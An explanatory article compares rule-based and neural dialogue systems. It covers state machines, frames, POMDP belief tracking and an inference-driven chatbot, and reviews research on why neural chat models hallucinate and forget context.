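# Control and fluency in rule-based and neural dialogue systems: the evidence on hallucination and forgotten context

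## What separates a rule-based dialogue system from a neural one?

A dialogue system is a program that converses with a person in ordinary language, by text or speech. Some dialogue systems carry out tasks, such as booking a flight or setting an alarm. Others, usually called chatbots, keep a conversation going. In a rule-based system, people write down in advance what the program may do and say at each point. In a neural system, a neural network composes the reply word by word, using numbers adjusted during training on large amounts of text.

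The earliest systems followed scripts. ELIZA (1966) matched the user's words against patterns, and the travel planner GUS (1977) introduced a form-filling design that dominated industry for more than thirty years. From 2011, researchers trained chatbots on social media conversations, starting with 1.3 million pairs of Twitter messages. Since about 2019, the field has moved to general language models, which answer a typed request by continuing the text.

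### One request through the classical pipeline

Suppose a customer writes "a table for two on Friday" to a restaurant's booking system. The classical design passes this message through language understanding, then a dialogue manager, then language generation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes this design in detail.

The understanding component turns the sentence into a small data structure. It identifies the intent, here booking a table, and fills in the slots, which are the named pieces of information the task needs (party size = 2, day = Friday). In the simplest systems, a programmer writes patterns to do this. A pattern for an alarm clock might list "wake me up", "set an alarm" and "get me up". Most systems instead use a trained classifier, which tags each word as the start of a slot value, the continuation of one, or neither.

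The dialogue manager then updates the dialogue state, the system's explicit record of where the conversation stands and what the user has asked for. After the first message, the state holds a party size of 2, the day Friday and an empty slot for the time. The manager uses a policy to pick the next action from this record. Early commercial systems had a simple policy of asking questions until every slot was full, then querying the database and reporting the result. Here the time is missing, so the next action is to request it. The generation component turns that action into a sentence, such as "What time would you like to come?" In simple systems, an author wrote the sentence beforehand.

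If the customer answers "half past seven, and make it three", the manager keeps Friday, replaces 2 with 3 and fills in the time. It can then look up the free tables, and the generator puts the result into another template.

Teng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAinsTOD*, write the same process as four functions. The first, NLU (natural language understanding), maps the user's message $U_t$ at turn $t$ to intents and slot values. The other three are state tracking, policy and generation:

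$$B_t = \text{DST}(C_t, B_{t-1}), \qquad A_t = \text{POL}(C_t, B_t, E_t), \qquad R_t = \text{NLG}(C_t, A_t)$$

Here $C_t$ is the conversation so far, $B_t$ the dialogue state, $E_t$ the result of the database query, $A_t$ the chosen action and $R_t$ the reply. A designer can read $B_t$ after any turn and see exactly what the system has recorded. But a mistake in one component affects the later ones. If the understanding component records "Friday" as Thursday, every later step will use the wrong day, even though it works correctly.

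Designers guard against misrecognition by having the system confirm what it heard. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three thresholds for the system's confidence that it has recognised the user's words. Below the lowest threshold, the system rejects the input and says that it did not understand. Between the lowest and middle thresholds, it asks the user directly ("Friday, is that correct?"). Between the middle and top thresholds, it includes the value in its next question ("What time on Friday?"). Above the top threshold, it does not confirm. Designers set these thresholds and can change them with a predictable effect.

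Engineers can train any of the pipeline's four functions on data, and industrial systems often mix rules and learning inside one component. A system counts as rule-based when people wrote the rules that choose the next action, whether as a state machine (a list of states and the transitions between them) or as a form to fill in.

### The same request through a neural model

A neural dialogue model takes the conversation as text and produces the reply as text, with no separate component for understanding or policy in between. Its core is a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word given the words before it.

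Jurafsky and Martin describe the steps in the opening chapter of the same book. The program first assembles one long text: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and the new message, "a table for two on Friday". It cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The network uses these lists to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The program picks the most likely token or a slightly less likely one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the network produces a special token that marks the end of the reply. The customer might then see "Of course! What time would you like?", which is much the same sentence as the pipeline's template.

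The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, which describes a chatbot trained on 147 million exchanges from the forum site Reddit, give it as

$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

where $S = x_1, \dots, x_m$ is the dialogue history, with all its turns joined into a single text, and $T = x_{m+1}, \dots, x_N$ is the reply. A toy example from Jurafsky and Martin shows the arithmetic. After "so long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44. Once "all" is part of the text, "the" gets 0.77. The continuation "all the" thus has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

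No factor in this formula measures whether the reply is true. If the reply so far is "We have a table at", the factor for "7:30" measures how well that token continues the text. The restaurant's actual bookings affect it only if somebody has put them into the text. DialoGPT used the same multiplication to produce "George Washington" when Zhang and colleagues asked for the first president of the United States, and "A black and white striped cat" when they asked which animal has black and white stripes.

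The formula also contains no dialogue state. "Two" and "Friday" appear among $x_1, \dots, x_m$ only as words in a transcript, not in slots that a programmer could read, correct or lock.

This point applies to the formula, but the network itself may well store something like a party size. Jurafsky and Martin cite studies that found information about grammar, meaning and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) in the internal numbers of language models. However, the designer has no agreed place to look up the party size.

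Builders can also make the model write out the state. Teng and colleagues train a single model to generate first the state, then, after a database query, the action and the reply, as one continuous text. This makes the state readable again, but it is now a prediction, with a probability $p(B_t \mid C_t)$, like any other text the model generates. Present-day agents, which are language models that can call other programs, work in a similar way. The model generates a call to the booking database, and the answer comes back as more text. The model's input then includes the true list of free tables, but the model still generates the sentence announcing one of them token by token.

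### Fluency, relevance, control and forgetting

*Fluency* is how natural and grammatical a reply is. A reader can tell that "We'd love to see you on Friday" is fluent without seeing the rest of the conversation. *Relevance* is whether the reply fits the conversation, so judging it requires the earlier turns. Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023) make the same distinction in *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*, a survey of work up to 2022. They treat fluency as a function of the reply alone, and relevance, which they call coherence, as a function of the reply given the history. In their example, somebody asks when the film *Pulp Fiction* came out, and the chatbot replies that Uma Thurman is a very popular actress. The reply is grammatical and agrees with the facts supplied to the chatbot, but it does not answer the question.

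*Controllability* is how far a designer can determine or guarantee what the system says and does. Suppose the restaurant must state its cancellation fee before every booking. In a rule-based system, the designer places that sentence before the booking step, and no booking can go through without it. With a neural model, the owner can put the requirement in the system prompt, which adds it to the text the network conditions on. That should make the model likely to state the fee, but someone has to measure how likely.

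*Context forgetting* is a reply that ignores, contradicts or misuses something said earlier in the same conversation. For example, a customer asks for a table for two, and three turns later the system asks how many people are coming. The system may still have the earlier remark in its input when this happens. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), the paper on the chatbot Blender, describes a user who tells the model about a dog and is later asked what pets they have. The paper argues that if the earlier remark is still in the model's input, the model has failed to make the logical link that the question is now pointless, rather than literally forgotten the remark. Blender could also lose remarks literally, because it had room for only 128 tokens of history and the first turns of a longer chat dropped out of its input. This maximum, called the context window, is hundreds of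 thousands of tokens or more in current models.

### Two meanings of hallucination

Researchers use *hallucination* in two senses, and a rate measured in one of them cannot stand in for a rate measured in the other.

In its older sense, hallucination is content that the source does not support. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the term first described machine translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence, and then spread to automatic summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) judges a summary only against its document. It separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent something in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add something the document does not contain. An extrinsic hallucination can be true, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) suggests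 that true additions could improve summaries. A reply is *faithful* when the source supports every claim in it.

In the newer sense, a hallucination is a false statement, regardless of the source text. Jurafsky and Martin define the word this way and emphasize invented people and facts. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the older sense "faithfulness hallucination" and the newer one "factuality hallucination".

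The restaurant example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the model is given an outdated listing that puts the Friday closing time at ten o'clock and does not mention parking or outdoor seating. The restaurant now closes at eleven, and it has a car park but no terrace.

| Reply | Supported by the listing? | True? | Hallucination as "unsupported" | Hallucination as "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
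| "We close at ten on Fridays." | yes | no | no | yes |
| "We have a car park." | no | yes | yes | no |
| "You can sit on the terrace." | no | no | yes | yes |

A rule-based system can produce the first of these replies as easily as a neural one. If it fills a template from an outdated database, it gives the customer the wrong closing time without inventing anything.

Liu and colleagues give an example of the opposite kind, in which a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street but, when asked where he lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher may well call that a hallucination, while a researcher who works on factual questions may not. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify a reference, meaning what counts as true and which source takes priority when sources conflict. A reply then hallucinates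 if at least one of its claims is false by that reference. This removes much of the ambiguity, but it does not make old and new figures comparable. Under their scheme, a claim that can't be checked against the reference is "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination, whereas summarisation researchers would traditionally count it as an extrinsic hallucination.

### The dilemma as researchers put it in 2021

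Finch, Finch and colleagues (2021) compared the two designs in *An Approach to Inference-Driven Dialogue Management within a Social Chatbot*, a report from Emory University. They wrote that neural chat models often hallucinate incorrect information or "seem to forget" what is in the conversation. These models also give developers little control over content, flow or style, which makes it hard to correct a fault or guarantee a behaviour, and the team considered that unacceptable in a production setting. Rule-based dialogue managers such as state machines, which recent entrants in the Alexa Prize chatbot competition relied on, allow far more control and, if properly designed, neither forget nor hallucinate. But developers have to write a rule by hand for each conversation state the system should handle, so they must foresee every path a user might take.

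Finch and colleagues wrote this to motivate a third design, which translates the user's sentences into logical statements and draws inferences from them. They did not measure either weakness in that passage, and the word "often" is open to question. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* reports that Blender relatively rarely forgot things or made factual errors when paid testers talked to it. There is reason to distrust that result, though, because the chats lasted 14 turns and stayed on shallow topics, and the researchers found it easy to goad the model into factual errors.

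The dilemma was also based on the systems of its time. Developers now train language models further to follow instructions and match human preferences, and the models can accept thousands of times more text as input than Blender could. Applying the 2021 case against neural models to those of 2026 therefore requires new evidence.

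## Why are rule-based and state-machine systems rigid?

Scripts like ELIZA's have rules for sentences, state machines have rules for points in a conversation, and frames have rules for pieces of information, so users run into different limits with each design.

### Scripts that match patterns

Weizenbaum (1966) illustrates ELIZA's method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program scans the sentence for keywords, finds "you", and tries the patterns listed under that word. One of them is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. It splits the sentence into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule inserts the third piece into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". Any other word could replace "hate", because no rule depends on what it means.

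A small change in wording can stop a pattern from matching. Weizenbaum's pattern (0 YOU 1 ME) allows exactly one word between "you" and "me", so it matches "It seems you hate me" but not "It seems you love and hate me". Once ELIZA has found a keyword, it deletes everything after the next comma or full stop. If a script turns "I am" into "How long have you been", the message "I am fine, but my brother is very ill" produces "How long have you been fine".

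For messages that match no other template, every script needs what *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) calls a null template, which holds replies that suit any message. ELIZA can also return to something said earlier in the conversation. When the user in Weizenbaum's sample conversation types only "Bullies", the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. Such replies seem reasonable because the script imitates a psychotherapist, who can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. They would not seem reasonable from a restaurant's booking line.

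ChatScript, a language for writing chatbots that Bruce Wilcox released in 2011, has patterns that allow more variation in wording. An author can write a pattern for a concept, such as any fruit, and can tie a rule to the question the chatbot has just asked. One sample script asks "What is your favorite food?" and has a reply for a fruit and a joke for a metal, but a user who answers "lasagne" gets neither. Another rule answers "I prefer rock music" to any question that contains "what", "music", "you" and a word for liking, in any order. The rule matches many phrasings of the intended question, but it also matches "What music do you not like?"

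Developers usually handle such cases by adding rules. According to *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation, the number of rules "skyrockets" as the system becomes more sophisticated.

### Counting the states of a restaurant booking

*POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) describes the conventional dialogue manager as a flow chart, with nodes for states and actions and arrows for user inputs. How large the chart has to be depends on how much freedom it gives the user.

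Suppose the restaurant needs five things for a booking: the day, time, party size, name and phone number. A system that asks for them in a fixed order needs six states, one for each number of filled slots from zero to five. A customer who opens with "Friday at half past seven, for two" will have to repeat the time and party size.

To accept the information in any order, the machine needs a state for every combination of filled and empty slots, which makes 2⁵ = 32 states for five slots. If it also confirms each value, a slot can be empty, unconfirmed or confirmed, and the number of states rises to 3⁵ = 243. Customers can also digress to ask about the menu, the parking or the opening hours, or to hear the last question again. To resume the booking where it stopped, the machine needs a copy of all 243 states for each of these four digressions, as well as the originals, which makes 243 × 5 =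 1,215 states.

The number of arrows grows even faster than the number of states. The fixed-order machine needs five, while the machine with 32 states needs 211 if one message can fill several slots at once (there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to pair a combination of filled slots with itself or a fuller one, and nothing changes in 32 of them). Programmers can avoid much of the copying by writing each digression once and storing the place to return to, but the system then depends on a stored variable as well as its list of states.

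These counts also ignore the values in the slots, so a booking for Friday and one for Saturday count as the same state. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, includes the values when he counts the states of a toy system that books travel between three cities. There are 6 possible trips, 9 combinations of slot status, 18 things the user can say and a yes/no flag for the first turn, which gives 6 × 9 × 18 × 2 = 1,944 states. Williams estimates that a designer drawing a flow chart can consider about 100 or 1,000 situations. In practical systems, the possible system actions alone often number 10¹⁰ or more.

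Commercial developers wanted the designer to specify what the application does in every situation that may arise. Pieraccini and Huerta (2005), in *Where do we go from here?*, called this requirement VUI-completeness, after "voice user interface". A developer can meet it only by keeping the number of situations small, which is easiest when the system asks narrow questions and accepts few answers.

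### What a frame saves and where it fails

A frame, the kind of form that GUS introduced, replaces the list of states with variables. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, show a typical frame for flights. Its origin slot accepts only a city and has an associated question, "From what city are you leaving?"

The restaurant's frame has five variables, each with a value and a status, and a handful of rules can run it:

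1. Put every value that the message contains into its slot and mark it unconfirmed.
2. If the customer agrees to a value, mark it confirmed.
3. If any slot is unconfirmed, ask about it.
4. Otherwise, if any slot is empty, ask its question.
5. Otherwise, make the booking.

Handling a digression takes one more rule, which answers the question and then returns to rule 3. The variables keep their values during the digression, so the author doesn't have to write copies. All 243 combinations of slot status can still occur, but the author no longer lists them. A sixth slot would triple the number of combinations to 729, but the author would add only one variable and one question.

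Suppose the customer says, "My mother uses a wheelchair. Is there a step at the door?" The frame has no slot for this. Rule 1 finds no value to store, so the system goes on to rule 3 or 4 and asks for the time. The restaurant can add a slot for wheelchair access, but another customer may ask about a guide dog or a birthday cake. A frame lets customers give information in any order, but only the information that its author planned to collect.

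### Missing paths, forced intents and canned wording

The wheelchair question can fail for three separate reasons, and a repair for one leaves the others in place.

The simplest cause of rigidity is a missing transition between states. A system may be able to answer a question about wheelchair access from its main menu but have no transition to that answer from the middle of a booking. Adding one solves the problem at that point in the conversation. In *Simplifying Dataflow Dialogue Design*, Meron (2022) calls state machines "notoriously difficult to scale up", especially for tasks that a user can complete in several ways.

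The system may also force the message into the wrong intent. Meron reports that industrial systems very commonly pair a trained intent classifier with a hand-written manager that works like a state machine. This gives developers control and needs less training data, but it limits what users can express. A standard classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its listed labels, so one label always scores highest. If the list contains "directions" but not "accessibility", the classifier may well label the question about the step at the door "directions", and the customer gets the street address. Developers can add a label for "none of these" or reject results with low confidence. But Williams shows, with data from a commercial phone system, that any confidence threshold accepts some errors and rejects some correct results.

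Even if the system finds the right intent, its prewritten reply may not answer the question. A customer who asks whether there is a step might be told, "Our restaurant is accessible. Shall we continue with your booking?" A follow-up question about the toilets would get the same reply.

Williams reports how often callers said something unexpected to three systems that AT&T ran commercially. Here, a grammar is the list of words and phrases the speech recogniser can recognise.

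| Question type | Distinct meanings | Answers within the grammar | Correct when within the grammar | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 92.3% | 99.8% | 92.1% |
| City and state | about 30,000 | 91.0% | 85.1% | 77.6% |
| "How may I help you?" | about 250 | 86.8% | 89.5% | 77.7% |

Even when the system asked a yes-or-no question, 7.7% of responses fell outside the grammar, and these accounted for nearly all of the errors on that question. Williams's examples include "Yes and I'm leaving tomorrow" and a question about which airport the system has recorded. With the open question, 13.2% of responses fell outside the grammar, and the recogniser got about another 9% wrong even though the grammar covered them. The out-of-grammar rates are an upper limit on the share of unforeseen requests, because they also include hesitations, silence and background noise. They come from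 telephone speech of around 2010, so they do not carry over to typed chat.

One way to make a list of intents less restrictive is to translate each request into a small program. Meron works on such a design, called dataflow, which researchers at Microsoft's Semantic Machines introduced in 2020. It turns "Cancel my 10 AM tomorrow" into an instruction to delete the event that starts at 10 AM tomorrow. Developers write the parts, such as "delete" and "starts at", and users can combine them in ways the developers didn't list. Other operations find something from an earlier turn or revise an earlier request.

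This makes the translation harder. A trained model reproduced the reference program exactly for 73.8% of requests with Meron's simplified notation and 72.8% with the original. Some of the mismatches may have been harmless, since two different programs can do the same thing. But a request still fails if it needs a part that no developer has written.

### What a state machine guarantees

In return for this rigidity, a state machine gives its designer guarantees that hold for every conversation, including those that nobody has tested. Formally, it consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of inputs $\Sigma$ and a function

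$$\delta: S \times \Sigma \to S$$

which gives the next state for each state and input. Each state has a reply or an action attached to it.

The designer can therefore read everything the system could ever say, apart from the values that fill the templates, and can also check the order of events. For example, if the restaurant must state its cancellation fee before every booking, a programmer can delete the state that announces the fee and search for any remaining path from the start to the booking. If none exists, no customer can book without getting the announcement. With 1,215 states, the search takes a fraction of a second. The same inputs also always produce the same replies, so a developer can reproduce a fault and confirm that a correction works.

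These guarantees apply only once the machine has received an input from $\Sigma$. They do not cover the earlier step, in which a recogniser or classifier turns the customer's words into that input. If the customer says "Don't book it yet" and the classifier returns "book", the machine will work as designed, announcing the fee and then making the booking.

Williams reproduces a failed conversation with the CMU Communicator, a travel system. The system asked for the caller's full name and misheard the answer as "Athens in Akron". It then asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or in Greece. The caller said "Neither", which the system recognised correctly but could not use, so it repeated the question. The caller gave in and said "Georgia", learned that the flight would leave from Athens, and asked to start over. After the caller confirmed this, the system asked for the departure city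 and misheard that answer too. Each of the system's responses was reasonable given the speech recogniser's output.

A state machine also does not guarantee progress, because a designer can prove that a path to the booking exists but not that a frustrated caller will find it. Repeating a request may not help, because people who correct a system tend to speak louder and exaggerate their words, and Jurafsky and Martin note that this kind of speech is harder for software to recognise.

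### Keeping a probability for every state

Mishearing does so much damage because a conventional dialogue manager tracks only one possible state at a time. From about 2000, researchers tried managers that keep a probability for every possible state, using a mathematical framework called the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Partially observable" means that the program has only noisy evidence of the true state, which here is what the user wants.

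The manager's record is a belief state $b_t$, which gives each state $s$ a probability. After the system takes action $a_t$ and receives new evidence $o_{t+1}$, it updates the belief:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \eta \, P(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum allows for the user's goal having changed since the last turn. The factor in front of it measures how well the new evidence fits each state, and $\eta$ rescales the results so they add up to 1.

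Suppose a customer wants Friday, and the system starts by treating Thursday, Friday and Sunday as equally likely. The customer says "Friday", but the speech recogniser processes it poorly and gives likelihoods of 0.5 for Thursday, 0.4 for Friday and 0.1 for Sunday. The system asks again and gets 0.1 for Thursday, 0.4 for Friday and 0.5 for Sunday. A dialogue manager that keeps only the best guess records Thursday and then Sunday, and is wrong both times. If the customer still wants the same day, a belief update multiplies the two likelihoods for each day. Friday gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the other two get 0.05 each. After rescaling, Friday has a probability of about 62%, although it was never the best guess.

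The system then chooses its action based on the whole belief state. In Williams's three-city example, the designer supplies rewards instead of rules: 10 points for printing the right ticket, minus 10 for the wrong one and minus 1 for each question. An optimisation program works out when asking another question is worth losing a point.

An exact calculation is impractical for a realistic system, which Young and colleagues estimate has more than 10¹⁰ states. Builders therefore approximate it by tracking only the most likely states, or by keeping a separate distribution for each slot and ignoring most of the links between slots.

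Young and colleagues report a test in which a simulated user asked about hotels, restaurants and bars in a fictitious town, with 5,000 conversations for each setting. A hand-written manager that used only the top guess did as well as the POMDP managers at low error rates. At higher error rates it did worse than they did, and a POMDP manager with a learned policy did better than one with a hand-written policy.

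A live trial in 2010 gave results similar to those from simulated users, who may behave unlike real ones. Callers to a bus information line in Pittsburgh reached either a hand-coded system or one of two POMDP systems. The hand-coded system, which had been refined for years, was slightly more successful when the speech recogniser made few errors, but the POMDP systems did better when it made many.

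These results concern mishearing, which is only one of the system's problems. The belief state assigns probability only to states the designer has defined. If none of them includes a need for wheelchair access, the system can't assign that need any probability, whatever the user says.

A learned policy also reduces the control described above. The possible actions are still on a list, but the designer can no longer tell from a chart when each will occur. According to Williams, researchers developed ways to build business rules into the policy. Such rules can restore part of the control. In 2013, Young and colleagues thought commercial deployment was "probably still some way off". One obstacle they named was the reward, because users who are asked whether a system helped them may say yes out of politeness.

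### Explicit state without a list of states

Finch and colleagues built their chatbot at Emory University to keep a readable state without listing the possible states in advance. The state is a collection of small logical statements. For example, "Tom watched a dog" becomes a watching event with Tom as its first argument and a dog as its second.

Developers write inference rules over these statements. One rule holds that if a dog wags its tail, the dog is happy:

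$$\text{wag}(X\ \text{a dog},\ Y\ \text{a tail}) \rightarrow \text{happy}(X)$$

Suppose the system has recorded that Fido, Spot and Dash are all wagging their tails, that Fido and Spot are dogs, and that Dash is a cat. The program looks for every way to fill in $X$ and $Y$ that fits these facts. It finds two, so it adds that Fido and Spot are happy but adds nothing about Dash.

To find these matches, the program treats the facts as a graph, with a node for each concept and labelled links between them. Each rule's condition is a smaller graph with blanks, and the program searches the large graph for copies of it. Such searches are generally slow, but the chatbot has to check hundreds or thousands of rules in well under a second, so the team wrote its own software to run the searches in parallel on a graphics processor.

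A rule applies whenever its condition holds, no matter how the conversation got there. The chatbot can ask "What do you like about the Avengers?" once it has recorded that the user likes the film. The user may have volunteered this, said it in answer to a question, or called the film a favourite, from which another rule infers liking. In one sample conversation, the chatbot talks about hiking first and comes back to the film later. A state machine would need a separate transition for each of these routes.

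Each reply joins a reaction to what the user said with something new. The program scores the candidates for each part by

$$0.75 \times \text{priority} + 0.25 \times \text{salience}$$

A developer sets each reply's priority at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0. Salience runs from 0 to 1 and falls with each turn in which nobody mentions the reply's concepts. The top priority is for replies that the situation requires, such as those on highly sensitive subjects. But a required reply with a salience of 0.05 scores 0.7625, so it ranks below an ordinary high-priority reply with a salience of 1, which scores 0.775. This should be rare, since anything the user has just mentioned has a salience of 1, but a state machine would rule it out.

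At the end of each turn, the chatbot keeps roughly the 100 most salient concepts in its working memory and removes the rest. A remark that neither side returns to can therefore be lost, although Finch and colleagues write that their explicit state avoids the forgetfulness of neural models.

The design mainly addresses missing paths. The system's vocabulary is still a hand-built list that gives each string of words only one meaning, so the program cannot distinguish a river bank from a savings bank. Developers also wrote the reply templates by hand, although the software adjusts tense and number. The team found the method harder for newcomers to learn than scripting a state machine, and each change to the logical notation invalidated much of the existing content.

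Finch and colleagues report measurements for only three of the language-analysis components. The most relevant is the parser, which identifies how the words of a sentence depend on each other and got 91.21% of these links right. If its errors were independent, it would analyse a sentence with ten links perfectly only about 40% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher, and some errors would not affect any rule. Finch and colleagues give no user ratings, no count of failed replies and no comparison with a state machine or a neural chatbot. They argue that the design is flexible by explaining how it works and showing three short sample conversations.

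## Why do neural chat models make things up?

A neural chat model can produce an answer to almost any question. Asked whether there is a step at the restaurant's door, it may reply "No, the entrance is level" even if its input contains nothing about the door, because that sentence is a likely continuation of the conversation. Researchers have traced such inventions to the training text, the training method, the tests that developers use and the way a model writes its reply. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

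### Training conversations that stray from their sources

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked whether chatbots learn to hallucinate from the human conversations they imitate. They examined Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, three English datasets used to train chatbots that discuss facts. Pairs of paid workers wrote the conversations with a text about the topic in front of them. In Wizard of Wikipedia, this text averaged only 27 words.

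Two linguists compared samples of the workers' replies with the text, including 200 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. They put each reply into one of five classes:

- *Entailment*: the text supports everything in the reply.
- *Hallucination*: the text does not support the reply.
- *Partial hallucination*: the text supports only part of the reply.
- *Generic*: the reply has no factual content, like "Sounds good".
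- *Uncooperative*: the text supports the reply, but the reply misleads the other person or does not fit the conversation.

In one count, 62.0% of the replies in the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset contained some hallucination (19.7% were entirely unsupported and 42.3% partly). The share was 66.5% in CMU-DoG and 63.9% in TopicalChat. Crowdworkers who judged 4,000 Wizard of Wikipedia replies found hallucination in 74.4% of them.

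Dziri and colleagues use the older sense of hallucination and apply it strictly, counting true facts from outside the text, opinions and personal memories, so their result does not mean that most of the human replies were false. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a human reply from Wizard of Wikipedia about the song "Hound Dog": "My grandpa heard Elvis sing it live in Memphis." No encyclopedia could support that, so Dziri's scheme would class it as a hallucination. The linguists also labelled the purpose of each reply, and found that 51% to 62% of the hallucinations, depending on the dataset, disclosed something subjective. Such disclosures are normal in conversation, but a chatbot that imitates them will claim relatives and memories it never had.

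Dziri and colleagues then trained three models on each dataset and had the same linguists judge 200 replies from each model on each dataset. The first model, GPT-2, is a general language model from 2019. The second, DoHA, handles the text and the conversation separately. The third, CTRL, is GPT-2 with control tokens, which are markers in the input meant to make the wording objective and well supported.

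| Who wrote the replies | Hallucinated, Wizard of Wikipedia | Hallucinated, CMU-DoG | Hallucinated, TopicalChat | Uncooperative, Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% | 42.0% |

GPT-2 hallucinated 15 to 19 percentage points more often than the people whose dialogue it was trained on. The evidence that DoHA also hallucinated more often is weaker. With samples of 200, a gap of less than about nine points could be chance, and DoHA's gap is larger than that only on TopicalChat.

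CTRL cut the hallucination rate to 36.0% on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42.0% of its replies there were uncooperative. Most of these copied large chunks of the text without adapting them to the conversation. On the other two datasets, CTRL hallucinated about as often as people did.

Dziri and colleagues found that the training data were full of unsupported statements and that GPT-2 produced even more of them. Their study doesn't show how much of the problem came from the data, because they had no model trained on a cleaned version for comparison. They suggest several reasons why GPT-2 made the problem worse, including the training objective, errors that build on each other and random sampling, but they left these for later work.

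### Likely continuations and true ones

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that cleaning the data would not have been enough, because a model would make things up even if its training text contained no errors. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. They use "hallucination" in its newer sense, to mean a plausible falsehood.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" first gives the example of asking a model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and telling it to answer only if it knows. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, raises the probability of whatever came next in the training text. Text about a birthday nearly always continues with a date, so a model learns the form of the answer from thousands of examples,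 but it can learn the right date only from text about that person.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks. One is to generate true statements. The other is to classify given statements as valid or invalid, in a test where half are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the second task, because one can label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They set the threshold at $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of plausible errors, and prove that

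$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the model's error rate as a classifier ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $V$ is the set of valid statements. $\delta$ measures calibration as the absolute difference between the share of the training distribution above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

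Suppose the model has learned that a person's birthday is one of 365 dates but has no information about which one. It gives each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability falls just below that, so the classifier labels every date invalid. It misclassifies only the true statements, which make up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. Nothing lies above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

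A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and the formula accounts for this through $\delta$. If the training text always gives a date, such a model always gives a reply that never occurs in the text, so $\delta$ is 1 and the formula's lower bound on the error rate falls below zero. But the goal of pretraining is to imitate the training text, and this model fails to do that. Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ is not zero, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would bring the model closer to the text, so pretraining tends to push $\delta$ towards zero.

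*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, gave a lower limit on how often models make up arbitrary facts, meaning those that follow no pattern. The 2025 paper extends this limit to questions and to models that can abstain. The limit depends on the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

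The reason is an old statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a restaurant's first 100 orders were for a dish that nobody else ordered, then roughly 20% of the next orders will be for a dish that nobody has ordered yet. In the same way, facts that appear once in the training text indicate how many of the facts people will ask about never appeared in it. The full theorem subtracts some correction terms:

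$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the share of facts seen once, $|E_c|$ the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and $N$ the number of training examples. The corrections matter. For a well-calibrated model and a 20% share, the guaranteed error rate is about 18% with 100 million examples but only 8% with one million. With 10,000 examples the theorem guarantees nothing.

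The limit fits the familiar observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in any large collection of text. But it fits badly with the fact that models have been notorious for inventing publications, since real publications also tend to appear many times, on personal web pages and in other works' reference lists. The paper's later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges this and suggests that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database.

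A poor fit between model and task can also explain errors about information in the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3". The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one D. Some researchers, however, class such a miscount as a reasoning error rather than a hallucination.

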